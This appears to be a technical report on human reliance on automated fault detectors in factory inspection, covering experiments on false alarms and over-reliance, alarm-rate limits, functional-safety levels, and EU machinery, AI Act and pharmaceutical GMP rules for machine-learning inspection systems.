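The students corrected most of the alerts' errors but made a few of their own, even when the alert was perfect. Students with no alert distinguished faults from normal readings better than students whose alert gave false alarms. They also did better than students whose alert missed faults, though that difference could be due to chance.

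The students who got false alarms also took longer to report a fault, at 1.91 seconds, compared with 0.88 seconds in the group whose alert missed faults and 0.82 seconds with no alert. They followed the target poorly even while the alert was silent, even though their alert never missed a fault. Apparently they kept checking the gauge, so the false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance.

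With only eight students per group, the size of these effects is uncertain. The alert with many false alarms also sounded 72 times, compared with eight for the one that missed faults, so Dixon and colleagues suggest that the interruptions themselves may have been disruptive. But other experiments had similar results. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes and found that frequent false alarms drew their attention to the gauges and away from other tasks. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) also found that false alarms affect both how people respond to alerts and what precautions they take when no alert sounds.

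None of these experiments used a factory inspection task, but they suggest that a false alarm, besides taking a minute to check, can slow the response to the next real fault.

### Siemens workers with and without an explanation

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran an experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each worker judged the same 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had missing, wrong or faulty components. An AI system gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. The researchers randomly chose some workers to also see a heatmap marking where the defect might be.

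The reported averages imply these errors per 200 boards:

| | Defects missed, of 28 | Good boards rejected, of 172 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Worker with score | 5.0 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Worker with score and heatmap | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

Workers who saw only the score made more errors of both kinds than the AI alone. Their main problem was that they overruled 6.5 per cent of the AI's correct verdicts. If they had accepted every verdict, they would have made five errors instead of 13. The heatmap reduced the share of correct verdicts they overruled to 1.4 per cent without slowing them down.

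Workers with heatmaps missed about as many defects as the AI, so their advantage came from rejecting fewer good boards. They overruled 96.9 per cent of the AI's wrong verdicts, but the AI made only five errors and every worker saw the same five, so this is little evidence of how well workers would spot other kinds of AI error. The experiment also had no group working without AI.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. This time people found more than the AI did. The radiologists found 90.4 per cent of the lesions with or without heatmaps, while the AI found five of seven. But even with heatmaps, they wrongly reported a lesion in about 10 of the 43 clear X-rays, compared with three for the AI. Heatmaps also didn't help the radiologists correct the AI's mistakes. The radiologists overruled 50.8 per cent of its wrong predictions with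 a heatmap and 57.7 per cent without.

A study of sleep recordings, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), also had mixed results. Experts working with AI typically did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual events, and some accepted its false positives. But when they used the AI to check their own work, their total counts were often more accurate than the AI's.

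### A second look after a robot

Over-reliance is most dangerous when the machine is usually right. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while the others saw marks they believed a robot had made when it inspected the boards earlier. The marks were correct for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 had no mark.

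The students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and those checking the robot's work found 3.3. The reported test statistic gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, which is modest evidence of a difference. Both groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area of each image. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who trusted the robot looked at the boards without really taking in what they saw.

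The second check was still worthwhile, although the over-reliance reduced its benefit. The robot's marks covered 91 of the 96 defects, and an average student would have raised that to about 94. Students working alone found only about 80 per cent.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether hiding the first inspector's findings helps. Participants searched for rare targets in simulated mammograms. When the second inspector couldn't see the first inspector's marks, pairs found 71 per cent of the targets, compared with 40 per cent for people working alone. Two independent people with a 40 per cent detection rate would be expected to find about 64 per cent, so there was no sign that either inspector relied on the other.

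In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks from a supposedly reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. When the marks stopped, they found 3.05 of nine targets, hardly fewer than the 3.21 found by people working alone. So seeing someone else's verdict doesn't always make people miss more targets. Cymek had earlier found a much larger drop in effort when people had other tasks to do at the same time, as many factory workers do.

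Experience may also protect against over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found that people relied too much on AI and four that didn't. All four used experts working in their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check carefully. Results from students may therefore exaggerate the problem in a factory.

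### The calculation with a reviewer

The example line's detector raises 9.5 real alarms and 99.9 false ones a day. Suppose a reviewer checks each alarm and stops the line only after confirming it. Working independently, the reviewer recognises 90 per cent of the real faults and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the false alarms:

- Real faults confirmed: 9.5 × 0.90 = 8.55
- False alarms confirmed: 99.9 × 0.05 = 5.0

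Now suppose the reviewer accepts 80 per cent of alarms without really looking, and judges only the remaining 20 per cent:

- Real faults confirmed: 9.5 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 9.31
- False alarms confirmed: 99.9 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 80.9

The table uses the earlier costs of 500 for a stop, 2,000 for an escape and 2 for a check.

| | No reviewer | Independent reviewer | Reviewer who accepts 80% |
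|---|---|---|---|
| Missed faults a day | 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Needless stops a day | 99.9 | 5.0 | 80.9 |
| Precision of the stops | 8.7% | 63% | 10% |
| Total cost a day | 55,700 | 9,900 | 46,700 |

Ignoring every alarm costs 20,000 a day, so stopping the line is worthwhile with the independent reviewer but not with the deferential one. The benefit disappears once the reviewer accepts about 22 per cent of alarms unchecked, so a fairly small lapse in attention can remove it.

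Even the independent reviewer almost triples the number of missed faults by dismissing about one real alarm a day. A person who sees only flagged units can't make up for this by finding faults the detector missed.

To reduce missed faults, the reviewer would also have to inspect the units that the detector passed. If the plant rejected a unit whenever either of them found a fault, and their errors were independent, the share of faults missed would fall to 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent, which is one missed fault every 20 days. A reviewer who accepted 80 per cent of the detector's passes unchecked would reduce misses only from 0.5 to 0.41 a day.

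Checking 10,000 units a day at five seconds each would take about 14 hours, and an independent reviewer would reject about 495 good units that the detector had passed. Faults would also be extremely rare, and Cymek notes that people searching for rare targets tend to miss more of them. About one in 11 flagged units has a fault, much closer to the one in seven in the Siemens experiment.

A reviewer can also repeat the detector's errors without deferring to it. If a shadow hides an empty screw hole in the camera image, a person looking at the same image may miss it too. Giving the reviewer the actual product, or a view from another angle, makes the two checks more independent. The reviewer can also record a verdict before seeing the detector's. But if only flagged units are sent for review, the reviewer already knows the detector flagged them.

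### How many alarms one person can handle

The usual limits on alarm rates come from control rooms in the process industries. Under ISA-18.2, an American standard, about 150 alarms a day per operator is very likely acceptable, about 300 is the most an operator can manage, and more than ten in ten minutes is a flood. IEC 62682, the international standard, uses similar figures. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, likewise lists fewer than one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in steady operation. These limits are based mainly on surveys of control rooms and industry experience, not on experiments that found the alarm rate at which operators start making errors.

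The example line's 109 alarms a day are within the limit of 150, although 91 per cent of them are false. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would produce 509 alarms a day, far above 300. But the limits don't apply directly to inspection, because a control-room operator may have to work out why a reactor is overheating, while a side-station worker only has to see whether a bracket is there. A plant could find its own limit by checking whether reviewers make more errors on busy shifts.

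In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tried to predict operators' errors from their behaviour. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, to handle three emergencies in a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87. The researchers recorded how many alarms occurred, how many the participants acknowledged, which screens they opened and how quickly they reacted.

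The best model was a Bayesian network, which represents how the measurements depend on one another. It classified 89.5 per cent of test runs correctly, while always predicting success would have been right for about 72 per cent. It identified 18 of an average of 23 failures in each test. The number of alarms was the most informative measurement, and reaction time was of no use.

This doesn't show that more alarms caused the errors, because an operator's wrong adjustment can trigger more alarms. In the hardest emergency, the researchers defined failure as reaching the reactor's highest temperature alarm, which adds to the count. They also counted alarms over the whole run, so the model classified finished runs and didn't warn of an error in advance. To use it for live warnings, a plant would have to test it on the measurements available several minutes before the failure.

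The participants also had different kinds of support. One group had none, another had a system that prioritised alarms, a third had on-screen procedures as well, and the last also had AI advice. For the hardest emergency, which caused a flood of alarms, the two statistical models gave these average chances of success:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 31% |
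| Prioritised alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Also on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Also AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The models gave conflicting results on whether AI advice helped or hurt, and a direct comparison found no significant difference in error rates between the groups with and without it. The evidence for prioritising alarms is better, because the group with prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group with no support. The plant triggered a similar number of alarms in both groups, so the benefit probably came from making the important ones easier to notice.

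Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes a smaller study by Besuijen, Blickensderfer and colleagues, in which eleven working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant dealt with a simulated compressor failure. They had to discover that a valve was stuck open while their display showed it as closed. Each operator did this four times, with either about 250 alarms or about five, and with or without software that carried out most of the shutdown. The software reduced the operator's actions from about 120 to eight.

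Operators reported a lower workload after 245 alarms were cut, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas before they found the valve. The shutdown software, which automated the routine steps, reduced both the workload and the amount of gas burned.

This supports automatic responses in a limited case. The compressor had definitely failed, and the software followed a procedure that the plant had used for years. The experiment didn't test what happens when software acts on a false alarm. The operators also knew that a valve would fail, which probably made them more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

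### What people say about ignored alerts

Aircraft maintenance companies have long worked with predictions that may be wrong. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that repair companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. The magazine's *Airlines Using Predictive Maintenance Reap Big Benefits* explains that airlines must be willing to remove parts that still work. An interviewee from Air France-KLM's maintenance business adds that no one can tell whether acting on a prediction was right until afterwards.

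Suresh Narayanan, who runs the repair company Jets MRO, told NBAA, the American business-aviation association, that companies typically act once a model predicts a 70 to 80 per cent chance of failure within a set period. Other signs, such as readings close to the manufacturer's limits, can prompt action too. On cost alone, waiting for a 70 per cent chance of failure would make sense only if acting cost about 70 per cent of the loss it prevented. A company might also set a high threshold because it doesn't believe the model's probabilities.

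These accounts help explain why people ignore alerts, but they can't show how often the ignored alerts were real. A technician who dismisses an alert may never learn that the part failed at another airport a month later. Companies may also define a successful alert differently. Boeing points out that the industry has no standard for tracking a predictive alert from beginning to end, which makes the alert's effectiveness hard to define.

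People are also poor judges of their own checking. The students who inspected after the robot missed more defects than those working alone, but rated their effort and performance just as highly. The ethylene operators felt less burdened with five alarms than with 250 but found the valve no sooner, judging by the gas burned. Inspectors' survey answers that they check every alarm carefully are therefore weak evidence that they do.

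A plant can test its reviewers. Airports add fake images of weapons to baggage scans, partly to keep screeners alert. A plant could similarly send 20 good units to the side station, each with a false alarm attached. The independent reviewer in the example would confirm about one of these alarms, and the reviewer who accepts 80 per cent of alarms would confirm about 16. Testing only with known faults wouldn't expose the careless reviewer, who would confirm nearly all of them.

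## What standards and law require before a machine acts

The evidence a manufacturer must produce depends mainly on what the alarm is for. An alarm that stops a robot before it hits someone comes under machinery law and functional-safety standards. An alarm that rejects a product comes under the customer's requirements or, for medicines, the regulator's. An alarm that only brings a repair forward usually comes under no special rule.

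### How safety standards rank a protective function

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system acting correctly. If someone reaches through the light beam in front of a press, a sensor has to detect the interruption, a controller has to trigger the brake, and the brake has to stop the press. Together, these three parts perform a safety function.

IEC 61508, the general standard, ranks safety functions in four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function needed no more than once a year, the level depends on the chance that it fails when needed (the probability of failure on demand). For a function needed more often, the level depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849, a standard for machinery, uses only the hourly measure and has five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e.

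| IEC 61508 level | Chance of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Closest ISO 13849 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b or c |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | None |

A rate of 10⁻⁶ means one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. The manufacturer works out which level a function needs. Under ISO 13849, that depends on how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. The manufacturer can choose any sensors and design that reach that level.

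### Why missing 5 per cent of faults doesn't earn a level

For a rarely needed function, SIL 1 requires the whole chain, not just the detector, to have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of failing when needed. A detector that misses 5 per cent of faults is within that range on its own. If the camera and the brake each have a 3 per cent chance of failing when needed, the whole function fails 10.6 per cent of the times it is needed, which is too often for any SIL.

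Most factory hazards also arise more than once a year. Suppose a detector has to stop a robot whenever someone reaches into its cell, which happens once a day. If the detector misses 5 per cent of reaches, it fails to stop the robot about once every 20 days, or 0.002 times an hour. That is about 200 times the SIL 1 limit. To meet SIL 1, the detector could miss no more than one reach in about 4,200. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 12,500 independent trials without a miss, and showing performance level d would take ten times as many.

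Passing such a test would still not qualify a detector for a level, because the probabilities in the table describe random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. Engineers can guard against these by installing two relays. If each fails 5 per cent of the time, independently, both fail together only 0.25 per cent of the time. Installing a second copy of the same neural network adds almost no protection, because if one copy misses a gloved hand, the other probably will too. IEC 61508 treats this kind of error as a systematic failure, which the manufacturer must control through the way it specifies, designs, reviews, tests and changes the system. ISO 13849 adds requirements for the system's structure, for its ability to detect its own failures, and for protection against a single cause that disables several parts at once.

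One criticism of the levels is that a rate of one failure in ten million hours looks far more precise than it can be, since nobody has watched one machine for that long. The usual reply is that manufacturers calculate the rate from component records, and that a common type of relay has run for many millions of hours across all its users. This is a good defence for relays, but a neural network trained for one line has no such record.

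Performance levels limit only dangerous failures, so a light curtain that needlessly stops the press ten times a day can still reach performance level e. The manufacturer decides how many needless stops are tolerable, but too many may tempt workers to bypass the curtain.

### What the standards say about machine learning

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to guard equipment that AI controls, and using AI to help design a safety function.

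The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review the first class fully under existing safety standards. The second class needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No adequate methods are known for the third. A rule with a few fixed thresholds could belong to the first class. A deep neural network would qualify for the second only if engineers identified additional methods that were sufficient.

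TR 5469 offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements, and a specification called TS 22440 is to follow, according to Nemko Digital, part of a certification company. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* covers requirements. Part 3 covers worked examples and was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. BSI, the British standards body, says the series applies to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. Until manufacturers have a finished specification, they must persuade an assessor case by case that a neural network is fit for a safety function.

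The easier course is to keep the network out of the safety function. A learned detector can stop the robot when a cable is missing, while a certified scanner and fixed limits on speed and force protect people. A missed fault then damages a motor rather than injuring a worker. But simple rules stop the machine more often. On Neuromeka's line, for instance, the fixed-distance rule would have delayed production far more than the uncertified neural network. A plant could recover some of that lost time by letting the network slow the robot early and setting the certified scanner to stop it at a shorter distance. The plant would have to show that this distance still leaves the robot enough room to stop.

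### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers companies that build machines for their own use as well as those that sell them, so a plant that designs its own robot cell has a manufacturer's duties.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to assess the risks and to design the control system so that errors in its logic don't lead to hazardous situations, but it sets no minimum detection rate. The manufacturer decides how to test the design and, for most machines, checks its own compliance. For certain riskier products, including devices that detect people, self-checking is allowed only if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has recognised as a way of meeting the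 law.

The rules are stricter for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An independent assessor, called a notified body, must always be involved. It can examine a representative design, the manufacturer's quality system or each individual machine. If the learning system is built into a larger machine, only the learning system needs the independent assessment.

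Several other requirements affect learning systems directly:

- The manufacturer must fix the limits of each safety function in advance. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times.
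- Data on the safety decisions of software must be available for a year, and a record of safety software versions for five years.

The regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself after a stop, but only if this creates no hazard. A robot can therefore retry a cable without human approval, provided nobody could have reached into the cell in the meantime. Releasing an emergency-stop button may permit a restart but must not cause one. The regulation's ergonomic principles include avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which counts against a design that relies on someone watching for rare alarms all day.

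A plant that adds a detector to an existing machine needs to check whether it has made a "substantial modification". This is a change the original manufacturer didn't plan, which creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new guards or similar protection. Adding a camera that only diverts units to a side track is unlikely to count. Adding software that restarts a robot automatically might, and the plant would then take on the manufacturer's obligations for the change.

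### Does a frozen neural network count as self-evolving?

Engineers train most factory detectors once and then freeze them. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that only a small share of AI systems keep updating themselves in use. If "self-evolving" covers only those systems, the compulsory independent assessment does not apply to most detectors.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is disputed. In a published question-and-answer session from CEN (2024), a European standards organisation, one participant argued that the term refers to further learning during operation. The reply was that predictability matters more than the name, and that manufacturers should treat a system as self-evolving if nobody can predict how it will react, but only when it performs a safety function. Intertek also favours an interpretation based on what the system can do rather than when it learns.

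The narrow reading is simpler to apply, and it addresses a real problem, because a model that changes after its test is no longer the model the assessor approved. The broad reading addresses a different problem, which is that even a frozen network can respond unexpectedly to a new glove or a reflection, but "predictable" has no agreed measure. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same image, yet engineers can't list in advance all the images it will get wrong.

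The European Commission's guide to the regulation should help, although it won't be binding. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. The Commission has since released four chapters on other subjects. The drafting group had not fully approved the AI chapter as of 11 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. A manufacturer that plans to sell a frozen safety detector in January 2027 would be wise to consult a notified body now.

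Standards also lag behind the law. Draft minutes from the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new AI requirements. Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but a product may need a supplementary certificate for AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised standards appear, and also to consider the state of science and technology, to avoid liability.

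### How the AI Act applies after the July 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs independent assessment. Manufacturers complained that the same component would have to meet both this law and the Machinery Regulation.

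The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, logging and monitoring after sale.

| Date | What changes for machinery |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect |
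| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements to apply |

The main worry is that this change may weaken protection, at least for the 18 months between the last two dates. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the EU has moved the obligations without abandoning them, and that the regulation's general safety requirements apply fully in the meantime. But it also says the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Nobody can yet tell, for instance, whether "accuracy" will mean a required detection rate or only a duty to report one.

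The definition of a safety component determines which factory detectors come under these rules. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is safety, as when a camera detects a person in a robot cell and stops the robot. A component with another purpose also qualifies if its malfunction would endanger people or property. Missed faults, false alarms, drift and late decisions can count as malfunctions. Purely financial loss doesn't count as a danger.

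A detector that looks for scratches and diverts scratched parts therefore falls outside the definition, even if its mistakes are expensive. The July amendment also excludes quality checks of "non-safety related aspects" from safety functions. The same detector could fall within the definition if its output also restarted a press. Neither text makes clear whether the definition covers a camera that checks airbags for missing parts. The camera is part of the inspection machine, not the airbag, but a missed fault could injure a driver.

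The draft guidelines also make the dispute over "self-evolving" less important, because they would treat an AI safety component as high-risk even where the manufacturer may assess itself by following harmonised standards. A camera system that protects people and uses a frozen model could therefore avoid assessment by a notified body and still have to meet the AI requirements in 2028. The guidelines date from May 2026, before the amendment, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company.

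Britain has no equivalent rule yet. The UK Government has said it is giving "due consideration" to the EU's changes, including those on self-evolving machines. Whatever it decides, British manufacturers that export to the EU will have to meet the new rules.

### Qualifying a station that rejects products

For ordinary products, the customer usually decides what evidence an inspection station needs. Car makers and their suppliers rely on measurement-system analysis, which tests whether a measurement is accurate and repeatable. For a check that only passes or fails parts, engineers typically collect about 50 parts whose true condition they know, including some close to the pass/fail limit. Three inspectors then judge each part three times without knowing the answer. To test a camera, the engineers can remove each part and put it back between judgements, perhaps on different shifts.

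The Automotive Industry Action Group, an American industry association, suggests in its manual accepting a check that judges at least 90 per cent of parts correctly, misses no more than 2 per cent of bad parts and rejects no more than 5 per cent of good ones. The customer and supplier choose the parts used to test the check and may agree on other limits.

The study's sample of 50 parts is too small to establish the miss rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a station misses no more than 2 per cent of bad parts, a plant would need to test 149 different bad parts without a miss. If 20 of the 50 parts are bad, the study has only 20 such trials, however often the inspectors repeat them. The repeated judgements are still useful because they show whether a part gets a different verdict when it sits slightly crooked or the light changes, which a single pass through 149 parts would not show.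 A plant that wants to divert parts automatically needs both kinds of test.

The 5 per cent limit for good parts also needs checking against the machine's response. On the example line, it might be tolerable if the machine sends parts to a side station, but not if it scraps them or stops the line.

Qualification shows how the station performed on the day of the test. To check that it still works, many plants run known bad parts, called challenge parts, through it at the start of each shift. If the station fails to reject one, the plant holds everything made since the last successful check. With three shifts on the example line, that could be 3,333 units. Hourly checks would reduce it to about 417.

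Challenge parts are good for revealing a dead camera, a jammed gate or software that someone has switched off. They are much less useful for estimating the detection rate, particularly if the plant uses the same part each time. A station may catch a bracket with a large gouge every morning for a year while it fails to detect half of the missing washers. It helps to rotate the parts and to choose faults near the limit of what the detector can find. Engineers also have to keep images of the challenge parts out of the training data, or the detector may learn to recognise those parts. They should run a few good parts through too, as in any test with seeded faults.

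### Annex 22 and the inspection of medicines

Medicine makers in the EU follow a guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Its proposed Annex 22 would be the first part devoted to AI. The draft published in July 2025 covers models in critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. It would cover a detector that decides which vials to reject.

The draft is more specific about evidence than the machinery rules:

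- **Test data.** The data must represent the full range of normal use, including rare variations, and be large enough for statistical confidence. It must cover each relevant subgroup, such as each type of defect. Experts or laboratory tests must confirm the labels.
- **Independence.** Developers must not have used the test data to train or tune the model. The company has to control who can see it.
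- **Acceptance criteria.** The company sets them before the test, using measures such as detection rate and false-alarm rate. They must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces.
- **Operation.** The company must control changes, monitor performance and check whether new inputs still resemble those in the test. If the model's confidence is low, the system should consider returning "undecided" instead of a verdict.

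These rules would exclude much of the published evidence on detectors. Los Alamos's ten defective parts are too few for a useful confidence limit, and a random split of pictures from the same rocket would fail the independence requirement. The draft also discourages artificially generated test data, so warped images of glue lines would need strong justification.

Comparing the model with the old process is difficult for many companies because they have never measured how well their inspectors perform. If inspectors find 45 of 50 defective vials in a test, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 78 to 97 per cent, which makes it a vague target. A fairer test gives the inspectors and the detector the same vials and looks at those on which they disagree. Matching the old process is also only a minimum requirement. If inspectors miss one defect in ten, a detector that matches them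 will too, and the company still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

The most contested part of the draft limits which models companies may use. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* explains that critical applications should not use dynamic, adaptive or probabilistic models, such as large language models, under the draft, though less critical ones could. A critical application could use a frozen image detector that always gives the same answer for the same image, but not one that learns from every correction, like the method Abbas and colleagues propose. Engineers could still correct a copy of the frozen detector, test it and install it as a new fixed version.

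Critics say the annex should regulate models by what they do, not how they work. GMP Publishing reports that this was a main theme of the consultation, and that many respondents asked for rules based on risk and intended use. In an interview with Cell & Gene (2026), Brendan Cuddy said the drafters would have to consider basing the text on a model's effect on the product instead of whether it is deterministic. There are strong reasons to keep the restriction on models that learn during use, since their test results may no longer hold. The restriction is harder to justify for a fixed model whose output varies a little, because engineers can measure the variation by repeating the test.

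The European medicines regulator received about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected to publish a final version by the end of 2026 (EMA, 2026). According to Scilife, a software vendor, the regulator's work plan schedules the final text to go to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described the annex as a consultation draft in its October update. Companies can prepare by measuring how well their present inspection performs and setting test data aside, since both would be useful even if the limits on models change.

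### When a maintenance prediction becomes a safety matter

A plant that uses predictions to schedule repairs can generally set its own standard of evidence without a regulator's approval. If the detector is wrong about a conveyor bearing, the plant pays for a needless repair or an unplanned stop.

This changes when the part protects people. The Commission's draft guidelines list an AI system that detects wear in safety-related parts as an example of a safety function. A model that predicts when the brake on a press will wear out could raise the same legal questions as a camera that stops the press, even if the model only books a technician.

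Acting on an alarm is also less risky than skipping maintenance because there was no alarm. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer's instructions to specify the inspections and maintenance needed for safety and, where appropriate, which parts wear and when to replace them. A plant that changes a brake early because of an alarm still complies with the instructions, and if the alarm was false, it wastes one brake. Skipping a scheduled inspection because there was no alarm departs from the instructions, and a missed fault may leave a worn brake in service.

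Maintenance managers object, often rightly, that fixed schedules make them replace parts with plenty of life left. The scheduled inspections can supply the evidence for changing those schedules. Each time technicians find a worn brake, the plant can check whether the detector had flagged it. If the detector had flagged all of 59 worn brakes in time, the plant could claim a detection rate of at least 95 per cent. For a brake that protects someone's hands, the plant would then have to ask the manufacturer or an assessor whether missing up to one in 20 is acceptable.
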